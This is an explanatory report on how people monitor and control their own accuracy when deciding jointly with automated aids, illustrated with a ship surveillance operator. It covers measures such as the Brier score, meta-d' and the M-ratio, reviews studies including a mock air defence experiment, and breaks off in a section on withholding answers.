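# Using metacognition to assess joint human and automation decision making: metacognitive knowledge and metacognitive control

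## What are metacognitive knowledge and metacognitive control?

Metacognition is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, which includes noticing how well one is remembering, perceiving or reasoning and adjusting it. Psychologists began studying it under that name in the 1970s, mostly in children and students. It is relevant to automation because people now make many decisions jointly with automated aids, which range from simple alarms to AI models. The quality of a joint decision depends partly on the person's metacognitive knowledge, which is their ability to tell when their own judgement is likely to be right. It also depends on their metacognitive control, which is how they use that knowledge when choosing whether to answer, check, ask for advice or hand the case over.

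An operator on a ship watches a surveillance display and classifies each contact (a vessel or aircraft detected by the sensors) as a threat or harmless. She can decide herself or delegate the contact to an automated aid, whose answer then counts as the decision. Suppose she would classify 70 out of 100 contacts correctly, and the aid is right 80% of the time, both on the contacts she would get wrong and on the rest. If she delegated exactly the 30 contacts she would get wrong, the aid would classify 24 of them correctly, and together they would get 94 out of 100 right.

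She can miss that score because she doesn't know when she is wrong, so her doubts fall on contacts more or less at random. If she delegates the 30 she doubts most, she gets 49 of the other 70 right and the aid gets 24 of its 30 right, for a total of 73. She would also score 73 if she knew which contacts she was getting wrong, and could say so if asked, but delegated for some unrelated reason, such as whenever the display got busy. Either way, she and the aid together do worse than the aid alone, which would score 80. The scores alone don't distinguish a failure of knowledge from a failure of control, but the remedies differ, since practice at judging her own accuracy wouldn't help an operator who already judges it well.

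### Two levels of thought

In a 1979 article, the psychologist John Flavell described metacognitive knowledge as beliefs about what affects the course and outcome of thinking. He sorted them into beliefs about persons, tasks and strategies. The operator might believe that she is less accurate at the end of a watch (person), that small craft close to shore are hard to classify (task), and that following a contact's track for ten minutes works better than going by its speed (strategy).

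Flavell's account of stored beliefs does not explain how a person uses them from one moment to the next. Nelson and Narens (1990) supplied a mechanism in *Metamemory*. They divided thinking into an object-level, where remembering and deciding happen, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, and it starts, continues or stops an activity. They compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control gives the meta-level no information about the object-level, so a system that controls itself also needs monitoring, which is logically independent of control even if the two are hard to separate psychologically.

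This independence makes the operator's two failures possible. Nelson and Narens sketched two incomplete mechanisms, one that sends commands without feedback and a "spylike" one that has information about the system but no power over it. The operator who knows which contacts she is getting wrong, but delegates for other reasons, is close to the spylike mechanism.

An experiment can easily fail to distinguish poor metacognitive knowledge from poor metacognitive control. Nelson and a colleague told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall all of them on a test, but the students recalled 49%. In Nelson and Narens' model, learners stop studying an item when their sense of having learned it reaches a target, so the students probably misjudged their own learning. But they may also have stopped early knowing that they had not finished, and Nelson and Narens wanted more research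 on the role of motivation.

*Metacognition*, by Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi, describes a later experiment by Metcalfe and Finn that separates judgement from memory more cleanly. Participants studied half of a list of word pairs once and the other half three times, then took a test. In a second block the researchers swapped the numbers, so that every pair had four study trials in all and participants recalled both halves equally well. Participants still felt surer of the pairs they had seen three times in the first block, and when asked what they wanted to study again, they picked the pairs they felt less sure of. They were using their judgements to control their study, even though those judgements did not match what they remembered.

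Metacognitive control does not always work well. According to Fiedler and colleagues, monitoring and control are closely linked in young and healthy people but less closely in some clinical groups, so researchers have to measure the link rather than assume it.

### Two uses of one term

Authors use "metacognitive knowledge" in two ways. Many follow Flavell and reserve it for lasting beliefs. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks between people and generative AI, defines it as beliefs about task demands and personal competence, and lists monitoring and control separately. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, also treat it as a person's explicit information about their own abilities and strategies. They acknowledge that some theories count such knowledge as a form of monitoring, and they attribute some of the neglect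 of metacognition in research on computer use to the field's inconsistent vocabulary. Other authors use the term for the judgments that monitoring produces about a specific case, such as that a particular answer about a particular contact is probably wrong.

*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes monitoring as drawing on both stable knowledge and feelings that arise in the moment, such as confidence or ease. A joint decision requires people to know how likely their own judgement is to be right, both in general and on the case at hand, so this report uses "metacognitive knowledge" for both. Monitoring produces the knowledge of the case at hand. Researchers usually observe it through confidence judgements, in which a person states or rates how likely an answer is to be correct. These reports are evidence about monitoring,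 but they can be distorted. Nelson and Narens recommended treating introspection the way a specialist in optics treats a telescope, as an instrument whose errors are themselves worth studying.

The general and the case-by-case parts can come apart within one person. The operator may know that she is right 70% of the time and have no idea which 30 contacts she is getting wrong. That belief is enough to tell her that an aid with 80% accuracy would do better if it decided everything. It gives her no help in choosing which contacts to keep. (Psychologists measure the match between average confidence and average accuracy as calibration, and the power of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as resolution.)

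### Where the feeling of being right comes from

In *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) extend Nelson and Narens's scheme from memory to reasoning and problem solving. They argue that people can't directly inspect the quality of their own reasoning and must monitor it using cues that are only partly reliable signs of accuracy.

Their central notion is the feeling of rightness, the degree to which the first answer that comes to mind feels correct. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. To study such answers, experimenters ask participants for a quick response and a rating of how right it feels, then let them think again. The stronger the feeling, the less time people spend rethinking and the less often they change their answers.

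Fluency, the ease with which an answer arrives, is the most pervasive cue. Quick answers feel right even when they are wrong. Topolinski and Reber showed that speed itself causes part of this effect. They showed participants a problem, then a candidate solution after a delay of either 50 milliseconds or 150 to 300 milliseconds, and asked whether the solution was correct. Participants accepted the faster solutions more often, including the wrong ones. This set-up resembles automated advice more than private reasoning, because the solution came from a screen rather than the participant's head. The results don't establish whether delays of several seconds, which are more typical of real aids, have the same effect.

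Familiarity misleads people in a similar way. They are more confident when they reason about familiar material, even when their background knowledge distracts them from the logic of the problem and they do worse. Experimenters can produce this extra confidence by priming people with the material. People also judge an anagram to be easier when it is pronounceable, rating HIWEN as easier than HNWEI although it is harder to solve.

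Conflict is a better guide to difficulty than fluency, though fluency is often a fair proxy too. When a problem brings two competing answers to mind, people feel less sure of their response, and they are right to, because such problems are harder. But people usually sense only the resulting certainty and cannot tell where it came from. An operator may feel sure about a contact because it resembles one from yesterday, and have no way of noticing that this is the reason.

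Ackerman and Thompson compare monitoring to a thermostat, which registers the temperature and can switch a furnace on or off. People who feel confident stop and act, while those who feel unsure hesitate, gather more information or try another approach, and those who feel unable to do the task may seek help or give up. In Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, the confidence people require before answering starts high and falls the longer they work on a problem. Some participants gave answers with confidence as low as 20%, even when they could respond "I don't know".

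This result is discouraging for delegation because it suggests that an operator who has already spent several minutes on a contact may enter a classification she barely believes, even when an aid could have taken the case. The inference is loose, because answering "I don't know" earns nothing, while handing the case to a competent aid might earn something. Ackerman and Thompson concede that psychologists know little about what makes people give up or turn to someone else, partly because many reasoning experiments don't let participants do either. Some more direct evidence comes from visual perception, where Fiedler and colleagues report that participants' confidence guided their decisions to get a hint that helped them choose between two options.

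Control sensitivity is how closely people's actions follow their confidence. In experiments that Ackerman and Thompson review, participants decided whether to submit an answer for marking, or whether to treat a fictitious disease. Confident participants acted on their decisions whether or not the decisions were accurate. High control sensitivity is therefore useful only to the extent that metacognitive knowledge is accurate, since overconfident participants acted when they should have held back and underconfident participants held back when they were right.

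### Ways of deciding jointly

In discussing learners who use language models, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes deciding how much work to hand to an external aid as an act of metacognitive control. What the person has to decide depends on how the work reaches them.

| Form of joint decision | What happens | What the person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before one's own answer | The aid's answer appears together with the case | Whether to accept it or work the case out independently |
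| Advice after one's own answer | The person commits to a provisional answer, then sees the aid's | Whether to keep the answer or revise it |
| Advice on request | The aid gives nothing until the person asks | Whether the answer is doubtful enough to ask |
| Alarm | The aid signals only when it detects a problem | Whether to act on a signal, and whether to go on looking when there is none |
| Delegation by the person | The person passes a case to the aid, whose answer counts | Which cases to keep |
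| Delegation by the machine | The aid passes some cases to the person and decides the rest | How much effort to give the cases that arrive and, where the rules allow, whether to overrule the allocation |

Researchers have studied these forms very unevenly. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a systematic review of 105 articles, identified 131 sequences of interaction between people and AI systems. In 67 of them the aid's answer appeared with the case, and in 28 it came after the person's own. Another 25 involved some kind of request, and only nine involved delegation in either direction. Of the 14 sequences in which people requested the aid's solution, only three made the request optional. Most of this literature therefore concerns people who receive advice whether they want it or not. It provides a good deal of evidence about how they treat the advice, but much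 less about whether they can identify the cases that need it.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier findings that people decide faster and feel more confident when they see the aid's recommendation first, while making a provisional decision first helps to reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations. Monitoring may explain this difference, because people who have already committed to an answer can weigh their own confidence in it against the advice. If they see the advice first, they may never form an independent answer, and they can mistake the ease of agreeing with the aid for knowledge of the case.

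An alarm's silence also gives the operator information. If the alarm often sounds falsely, she has to decide which signals to respond to, and if it misses real threats, she has to decide how much to check while it is silent. An operator can be good at one of these decisions and poor at the other.

People need the most self-knowledge when they decide which cases to delegate to the aid. In many experiments they hand a case over without seeing the aid's answer and cannot supervise it afterwards, so they have only an estimate of their own chances of being right to go by. They need much less self-knowledge when the aid delegates to them, because its own assessment selects the cases. Their metacognition then matters mainly for how carefully they handle the cases they receive, although in one study in the review people could object to the allocation and take a decision back.

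### Knowing oneself and knowing the aid

To delegate well, the operator needs to know about the aid as well as herself. If all errors are equally bad and handing over has no downside of its own, she should delegate a contact when *p*(aid), the probability that the aid's answer is right, is greater than *p*(self), the probability that hers is. Low confidence alone is not enough reason to delegate, so an operator who is only 60% sure should still keep the contact if the aid gets half of such contacts wrong. One who is 90% sure should give it up if the aid is right 97% of the time.

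Tankelevitch and colleagues compare a user of generative AI to a manager who must decide whether to delegate work to a team and then judge the results. Research on physicians distinguishes self-monitoring from system-monitoring. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) describes a person's knowledge of the aid as a mental model, a set of beliefs about what the AI can do and what will happen if they use it. Trust, a person's belief or attitude about how dependable the aid is, is part of this knowledge. Reliance is the behaviour of following the aid's advice or delegating to it. A person can trust an aid highly but seldom rely on it, for instance because they trust themselves more.

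Steyvers and Kumar report that in trivia tasks, participants relied heavily on estimates of their own ability when estimating other people's, but not when estimating an AI's, and they generally expected the AI to do better. When people get many chances to use or ignore an AI's advice, they can combine their knowledge of themselves and of the AI quite well. In experiments by Tejeda and colleagues, participants' reliance on the AI varied with their own confidence, the AI's displayed confidence and its overall accuracy, and their strategy was close to the best available.

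People who seem to misjudge an aid may actually be misjudging themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred to rely on human judgement, although the algorithm was more accurate on average. Many readers took this as aversion to algorithms, but Steyvers and Kumar suggest that the participants may have been correct to lower their opinion of the algorithm and failed to see that they would do no better on the same problems. They also point out that participants chose whether to delegate only once and never learned the consequences, so the experiment provides little evidence about how selectively people delegate with practice.

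Some designers try to give operators knowledge of the aid directly. Schulze and colleagues propose a maritime surveillance system that learns an expert's pattern of decisions and models its own reliability from the features of each situation, so the operator gets an estimate of *p*(aid) for each contact. With neither this estimate nor feedback on who was right, people judge the aid by whether its answers match their own in cases they feel sure of. Steyvers and Kumar cite evidence that people can adjust their reliance sensibly this way. This method relies on people being mostly right when they feel sure. For example, an operator who confidently misclassifies fishing boats will trust the aid less each time it classifies one correctly.

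## How is a person's knowledge of their own accuracy measured?

Researchers measure a person's knowledge of their own accuracy by asking how confident the person is in each of many decisions, then comparing that confidence with whether the decisions were correct. Suppose the ship's operator classifies 100 contacts without any aid. After each one she says whether she is "sure" or "unsure", and someone later establishes what the contact really was. She gets 70 right, as before.

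| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Unsure | 19 | 21 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

She is right on 85% of the contacts she is sure about and on 47.5% of the others, so she has some idea of where her errors are. Most indices of metacognitive knowledge reduce a table like this to a single number. They differ in how much that number also depends on things like how good she is at the task or how freely she says "sure".

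### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is only measurable if the confidence judgements are probabilities. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that a rating of "4" means little outside the experiment it comes from, whereas anyone can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often the person was right. So suppose that by "sure" the operator means 90% and by "unsure" she means 60%. Her mean confidence is then 78%, and the simplest index is a subtraction:

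over- or underconfidence = mean confidence − proportion right = 0.78 − 0.70 = +0.08

A positive result means overconfidence, which is also the usual finding in research on probability judgements.

Mean confidence can match overall accuracy by chance. Suppose an operator reported 100% confidence on 40 contacts and 50% on the other 60, and was right on 70% of each group. Her mean confidence would be exactly 70%, the same as her accuracy, although she was overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second. Researchers therefore also check calibration at each confidence level. The operator in the table is overconfident at both levels, by 5 points when she is sure (90% confidence against 85% accuracy) and by 12.5 points when she is unsure (60% against 47.5%).

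Good calibration doesn't guarantee resolution, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An operator who is right 70% of the time could say "70%" every time and have perfect calibration but no resolution. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, makes the same point about weather forecasters, who can easily produce well-calibrated forecasts if those don't need resolution.

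In Fleming and Lau's example of the opposite case, someone answers general-knowledge questions and gets 60% right. She gives every right answer a 90% chance of being right and every wrong answer an 80% chance. Her mean confidence is 86%, so she is badly overconfident, but a listener who noticed the pattern could pick out all her errors.

### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and resolution. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *c*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

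Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *c*)²

Lower is better, and the operator scores 0.184. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = *O* + *C* − *R*

*O* = *p*(1 − *p*)

*C* = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ⱼ(*f*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)²

*R* = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ⱼ(*p*ⱼ − *p*)²

Here *p* is the overall proportion right, *n*ⱼ is the number of answers at confidence level *j*, *f*ⱼ is the probability the person stated at that level, and *p*ⱼ is the proportion she got right at that level. *O* depends only on her accuracy. *C*, the calibration part, measures miscalibration, so it grows as her stated probabilities get further from the proportions she got right. *R*, the resolution part, lowers the score.

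For the operator, *O* is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210. *C* is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.85)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.475)² = 0.008, and *R* is 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.475 − 0.70)² = 0.034. Her score is 0.210 + 0.008 − 0.034 = 0.184. If she had said "70%" every time, she would have scored 0.210.

The total score alone can mislead. The person in Fleming and Lau's example separates her right and wrong answers perfectly, yet she scores 0.262, which is worse than the 0.240 she would get by saying "60%" to every question. Her miscalibration raises her score by more than her resolution lowers it. Judging whether she can spot her own errors requires looking at *R*.

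*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (2018) lists several weaknesses of the parts. Murphy's method needs forecasts in a limited number of bins, so researchers often have to round the raw answers first. The estimates of the parts are biased in finite samples, and it is hard to say whether a given value is large. The operator's 0.034 looks tiny, for example, but the most she could have reached with her accuracy is 0.210.

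### Gamma and the type 2 ROC curve

Many experiments use ratings that are not probabilities, so calibration is out of reach and only resolution remains. One way to measure it is to compare pairs of answers. The operator's 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong. In 51 × 21 = 1,071 pairs she was surer of the right answer, in 9 × 19 = 171 she was surer of the wrong one, and in the remaining 858 she was equally sure of both. The Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation uses the first two numbers:

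gamma = (1,071 − 171) / (1,071 + 171) = 0.72

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. The ordinary correlation between confidence and accuracy, called phi, is 0.40 for the same table. Gamma is higher partly because it leaves out ties.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise, supplies another approach. Its users call the classification itself the type 1 task, and judging whether one's classification was right the type 2 task. The operator's type 2 hit rate is the chance that she is sure given that she is right, and her type 2 false-alarm rate is the chance that she is sure given that she is wrong:

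*H*₂ = P(sure given right) = 51/70 = 0.73

*F*₂ = P(sure given wrong) = 9/30 = 0.30

With a finer scale of confidence, researchers can draw the line between "sure" and "unsure" at each step of the scale in turn. Every position gives a pair of rates, and plotting *H*₂ against *F*₂ for all of them produces the type 2 ROC curve (ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a term from radar). The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone whose confidence is worthless and 1 for someone who always knows. The operator has only one point. Joining it to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives

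area = (1 + *H*₂ − *F*₂) / 2 = (1 + 0.73 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.71

This equals the chance that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, if ties count as half.

A single overall rating cannot replace these answer-by-answer records. An operator who rates herself "very good" may be unaware of her errors or reluctant to admit them, and one rating cannot show which. Fleming and Lau make this objection to studies in clinical and social psychology that compare one self-rating with one test score.

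### Why accurate people seem to know themselves better

The problem with all these measures of resolution is that they tend to rise when the task gets easier. Fleming and Lau explain this with the extreme case of someone guessing between two options. She gets half her answers right by chance and has no way to tell which half, so her resolution must be zero. As accuracy rises from chance to near perfect, the evidence for judging an answer improves along with the evidence for choosing it.

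Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, work this out in detail. In their model, each contact gives the operator a certain amount of evidence, *x*. Harmless contacts tend to give low values and threats high ones, in two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is *d*′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well she can tell the two apart. She says "threat" when *x* is above some criterion *c*. Researchers recover *d*′ from her answers:

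*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the proportion of threats she calls threats, the false-alarm rate is the proportion of harmless contacts she calls threats, and *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If she saw 50 of each kind and got 35 of each right, the rates are 0.70 and 0.30, and *d*′ is 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05 (with rounding).

Confidence comes from the same evidence. She is sure when *x* lies more than some distance *k* from her criterion, on either side. If she has no leaning towards either answer, the model gives

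*H*₂ = Φ(*d*′/2 − *k*) / Φ(*d*′/2)

*F*₂ = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *k*) / Φ(−*d*′/2)

where Φ(*y*) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below *y*. Once *d*′ is fixed, the only thing left to vary is *k*, so each level of skill has exactly one type 2 curve.

Suppose an observer uses all her evidence when she judges her answers, and *k* is 1. At *d*′ = 1, she gets 69% of contacts right. She is sure of 45% of her right answers and 22% of her wrong ones, which gives a one-point area of 0.61. At *d*′ = 2, she gets 84% right and is sure of 59% of her right answers and 14% of her wrong ones. The area rises to 0.73, although her insight has not improved.

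### Meta-*d*′ and the M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau's remedy is to run the model backwards. They take the observed type 2 rates and look for the value of *d*′ at which an observer who used all her evidence would have produced them. They call this value meta-*d*′. With several levels of confidence, software searches for the value that fits all the points best. Because meta-*d*′ and *d*′ are in the same units, dividing one by the other gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency:

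M-ratio = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

An M-ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence is as informative as her accuracy allows. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as 70% efficiency, meaning that 30% of the evidence behind a decision is lost by the time the person judges the decision.

The operator's rates of 0.73 and 0.30 correspond to a meta-*d*′ of about 1.89. Her *d*′ is 1.05, so her M-ratio is about 1.8, which seems too high. According to the model, someone with her accuracy who is sure on 73% of her right answers should be sure on 51% of her wrong ones, but she is sure on only 30%.

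One possible explanation is that she gets more information after answering, for instance by noticing that she pressed the wrong key. But varying difficulty can have the same effect. Suppose 60 of the contacts were easy and 40 were so hard that she was practically guessing, and she said "sure" to every easy one and "unsure" to every hard one. That would produce exactly the table above. She would know which contacts were hard, which is useful if she can hand contacts over, but not which of the hard ones she had got wrong. Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice*, warn that the M-ratio works only when difficulty and performance are constant, and can be inflated otherwise. A real watch would rarely meet this condition.

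Meta-*d*′ also cannot distinguish between causes of poor efficiency. Fleming and Lau note that a person whose standard for "sure" varies between cases gets the same low score as a person whose judgement of the evidence is noisy. The difference would matter to a trainer, who might fix a varying standard by agreeing with the person on what "sure" means.

People may also need different amounts of evidence to feel sure of different answers. An operator might need only modest evidence to feel sure that a contact is a threat, but much more to feel sure that one is harmless. Maniscalco and Lau show that this difference can lower the overall type 2 hit rate from 0.59 to 0.54 at the same false-alarm rate, with no change in the evidence. They therefore fit the two kinds of answer separately within one model, and also offer a version of meta-*d*′ for each kind of answer alone. That version would suit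 a surveillance task, where being wrongly sure that a contact is harmless is probably the worse mistake.

### How well the measures perform

Until recently, researchers had mostly assumed that these measures work as intended. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 of them on six large datasets. In these datasets, people made two-choice visual judgements, such as whether a grid held more Xs or Os, and rated their confidence.

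He first checked that the measures respond to self-knowledge. He took real data and changed a few of the confidence ratings, lowering them by one point on right answers and raising them by one point on wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, changing 6% of the trials cut the average meta-*d*′ from 1.14 to 0.72, so a few changed ratings can lower the score a lot if they all go in the wrong direction.

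He then compared harder with easier trials, and recoded the ratings to imitate people who lean towards low or high confidence. The table gives the results for the measures described so far, and the invented operator's scores. The effects are in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The last column shows how well scores from different days agreed, with 1 being perfect agreement.

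| Measure | Operator's score | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher average confidence | Agreement between days (400 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.40 | 1.34 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Gamma | 0.72 | 2.95 | −0.61 | 0.71 |
| Type 2 area | 0.71 | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Meta-*d*′ | 1.89 | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| M-ratio | 1.80 | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The first four measures depend so heavily on accuracy that comparing two people on them is almost the same as comparing their skill. The M-ratio, which divides meta-*d*′ by *d*′, removes most of this dependence but slightly overcorrects. Subtracting *d*′ from meta-*d*′ works less well, with an effect of −0.58. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, had already advised against subtraction for the same reason and found that even the M-ratio is not fully independent of accuracy.

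The effects of average confidence are more surprising, since Fleming and Lau recommended the type 2 area over gamma because it is in theory free of such bias. The theory applies to the whole curve, but people who use a coarse scale supply only a few points on it. Suppose two operators have a *d*′ of 2 and equally good insight, but one says "sure" when the evidence is at least 1 unit past her criterion and the other only when it is at least 2 units past. The first is sure on 59% of her right answers and 14% of her wrong ones, which gives an area of 0.73 and a gamma of 0.79. The second is sure on 19% and 1%, which gives an area of 0.59 and a gamma of 0.93. The second operator has a smaller area and a higher gamma, although the two differ only in how they use the word "sure". The signs in Rahnev's results follow the same pattern.

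A leaning towards one answer over the other had little effect on any measure, but that result comes from only ten people.

The reliability of these scores depends on the number of trials. When Rahnev computed each score separately from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, the two halves correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 trials and at 0.42 with 50. Guggenmos had found a correlation of about 0.7 for the M-ratio even with 400 to 600 trials. Rahnev attributes the difference to Guggenmos's use of many datasets that mixed several conditions.

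Agreement between days was much worse. In the only suitable dataset, where 70 people did the same task on six days, the M-ratio's agreement was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400, so a person's low M-ratio on one day is weak evidence that it will be low on another. The first four measures did better, but perhaps only because they partly measure skill, which is more stable. Average confidence was by far the most stable, with agreement above 0.86 however few trials Rahnev used, so how confident someone sounds is a lasting trait.

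The within-day and between-day figures are hard to reconcile. Agreement between days nearly doubled with 400 trials instead of 100, but it should barely have improved if 100 trials already measured a person's M-ratio on a given day with a reliability of about 0.85. Until someone explains this, the between-day figures are safer to use for ranking or selecting operators.

Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default, because no other measure clearly beat it. He recommends using several measures, a single level of difficulty and a fairly easy task (a *d*′ above 1, or about 69% right), with at least 100 trials per person and ideally 400 for comparing individuals. *metasignal* (2026), a Python package, now computes all 17 measures, so using several takes little extra work. Getting enough errors is harder. Rahnev excluded people who were more than 95% accurate because their scores can be unstable,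 and many working operators may well be that accurate. An operator who is right 97% of the time makes three errors in 100 contacts, which is too few to show whether she can recognise them.

### Tasks with more options or changing difficulty

Meta-*d*′ requires a choice between two options, but many real decisions have more options or are open-ended. According to *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), researchers who apply the method to answers scored only as right or wrong, as in tests of language models, have to treat correctness as the stimulus. Both *d*′ and meta-*d*′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so the M-ratio ends up close to 1 regardless of how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A team comparing an operator's M-ratio with that of an AI aid could easily make this mistake.

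Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure that does not assume bell curves. His meta-*I* is the mutual information between accuracy and confidence, or how much hearing a confidence judgement reduces uncertainty about whether the answer was right. A listener who knows only that the operator is right 70% of the time has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each answer. Hearing her say "sure" or "unsure" reduces this to 0.77 bits on average, so meta-*I* is about 0.12 bits, or 13% of the original uncertainty.

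Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, tested measures of this kind on people who judged whether two photographs showed the same face. The measures agreed with one another on these data, as they had in simulations. However, the amount of information is the same when someone's confidence is reliably backwards, so an operator who was sure whenever she was wrong could get an excellent score. Researchers who use such measures should therefore also check whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy.

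Changing difficulty is a problem whenever people are still learning. Ershadmanesh and colleagues had 54 participants choose repeatedly between two slot machines, whose average payouts swapped every 18 to 22 trials, and rate their confidence each time. The researchers fitted one learning model to the choices and another to the confidence ratings, then simulated the game with each model. The confidence-based model picked the better machine 71% of the time, and the choice-based model 76% of the time. Dividing the confidence-based model's score by the choice-based model's score for each participant gives a counterpart of the M-ratio. This ratio was unrelated to how well participants actually played (*r* = −0.07).

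The idea could be useful for operators who are still learning a task. But participants picked the better machine 86% of the time, so the ratio compares two models that both perform worse than the people they represent. In the same study, a simple squared-error score, related to the Brier score, correlated at 0.77 with participants' average rating, which shows how much such a score can depend on general confidence.

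### A test with mock air defence operators

These methods come mostly from laboratory studies that use simple visual tasks. Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump (2018), in *Measuring Decision Accuracy and Confidence of Mock Air Defence Operators*, tried a simpler measure in a setting close to the operator's. They recruited 60 people at the University of Liverpool, none with experience of naval warfare, and showed them a simulated radar screen with aircraft, an air lane and a no-fly zone. Four experts with long naval experience had helped write the scenario.

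Each participant made 30 decisions. For each one, they had 20 seconds to choose among three options and rate their confidence from 0 to 5. An answer counted as right if it matched the option the experts had agreed was best. Ten decisions were highly critical, such as responding to an aircraft that showed hostile intent, ten were moderately critical, and ten were routine. The researchers also varied the load by running the scenario in 20, 30 or 45 minutes, with more aircraft to watch in the faster versions.

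The within-subject confidence–accuracy relation measures how closely each participant's confidence followed the correctness of their own decisions. A positive value means that the person was more confident when right than when wrong.

The average was 0.02. Participants' confidence was 70.6% of the maximum when they were right and 71.9% when they were wrong, so on average it did not help identify their errors. Neither load nor criticality significantly affected the relation between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy was 45%, which the researchers describe as just below chance, although guessing among three options would give 33%. Participants got the most right on the highly critical decisions (5.3 out of 10, against 3.6 for routine ones) but were no more confident about them. Those who felt they had a good grasp of the situation were more confident (*r* = 0.63) but not more accurate.

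The scores give no sign that some participants knew their own accuracy better than others. *Measuring the Meta and Cognitive abilities of Air Defence Operators* (Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump, 2017), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives the standard deviation of the scores across participants as 0.2. If nobody had any self-knowledge, correlations based on 30 decisions would still have a standard deviation of about 0.19 through chance alone. Using the measure to select personnel, as the researchers hoped to do, would require many more decisions per person. The group average is more trustworthy, because chance errors largely cancel out over 60 people.

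There are also reasons not to generalise from that average to air defence. On routine decisions, participants were barely better than guessing, so there was little for them to know about their own accuracy. The experts had written the three options to be of "reasonable equivalence", so some answers counted as wrong may have been defensible. The participants were also novices, and the researchers suggest that the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which unskilled people overrate themselves, may explain their high confidence. The poor resolution could be explained more simply by Fleming and Lau's argument that people with low accuracy have little evidence with which to judge their own answers, even if they use all of it.

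The claim of overconfidence is even weaker. A rating of 3.5 out of 5 doesn't mean that a person thinks they have a 70% chance of being right, so comparing it with 45% accuracy doesn't measure calibration. Asking for probabilities would have solved this without any drawback.

The experiment did not include an automated aid, so it can provide a baseline for metacognitive knowledge. That baseline is discouraging, because participants would have done little better by handing over the decisions they doubted most than by handing over decisions at random. The experiment provides no evidence about whether they would have acted on their doubts or how well they would have judged an aid.

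## How is control measured separately from knowledge?

To measure control, researchers let people choose what to do with each answer and check whether the choice follows their confidence. The operators in the mock air defence task rated their confidence, but they had to enter a decision every time, so the ratings had no consequences. An experiment on control adds an option such as leaving a question blank, looking for longer or handing the case over.

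### Answering, rating and withholding

The standard design comes from research on memory. A witness can make her testimony more dependable by saying "I don't remember" when her answer would probably be wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, modelled how people decide whether to answer. In their model, a person retrieves her best answer, estimates the probability that it is right (monitoring), and volunteers it if that probability reaches a threshold (control). The model has three quantities to measure. Monitoring effectiveness is another name for resolution, control sensitivity is how closely volunteering follows confidence, and the response criterion is the threshold.

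In their first experiment, 71 students took a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the probability that each answer was right. The second time, they could leave questions blank. A right answer earned one shekel and a blank earned nothing. A wrong answer cost one shekel for half the students (the moderate incentive) and ten for the others (the high incentive). The forced answers from the first round are needed to show whether a student would have been right or wrong on a question left blank in the second.

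Among students who wrote their own answers, confidence had a gamma correlation of 0.87 with being right and 0.97 with volunteering the answer. Among those who chose from five options, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.93. Both groups therefore followed their confidence more closely than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better basis for deciding.

To estimate each student's criterion, Koriat and Goldsmith tested every confidence level the student had used to see how well it worked as a threshold, and kept the one that matched the most choices. These thresholds matched 92% of all choices. They averaged 0.61 under the moderate incentive and 0.84 under the high one, so the students adjusted in the right direction but fell short of the optimal change, from 0.50 to 0.91.

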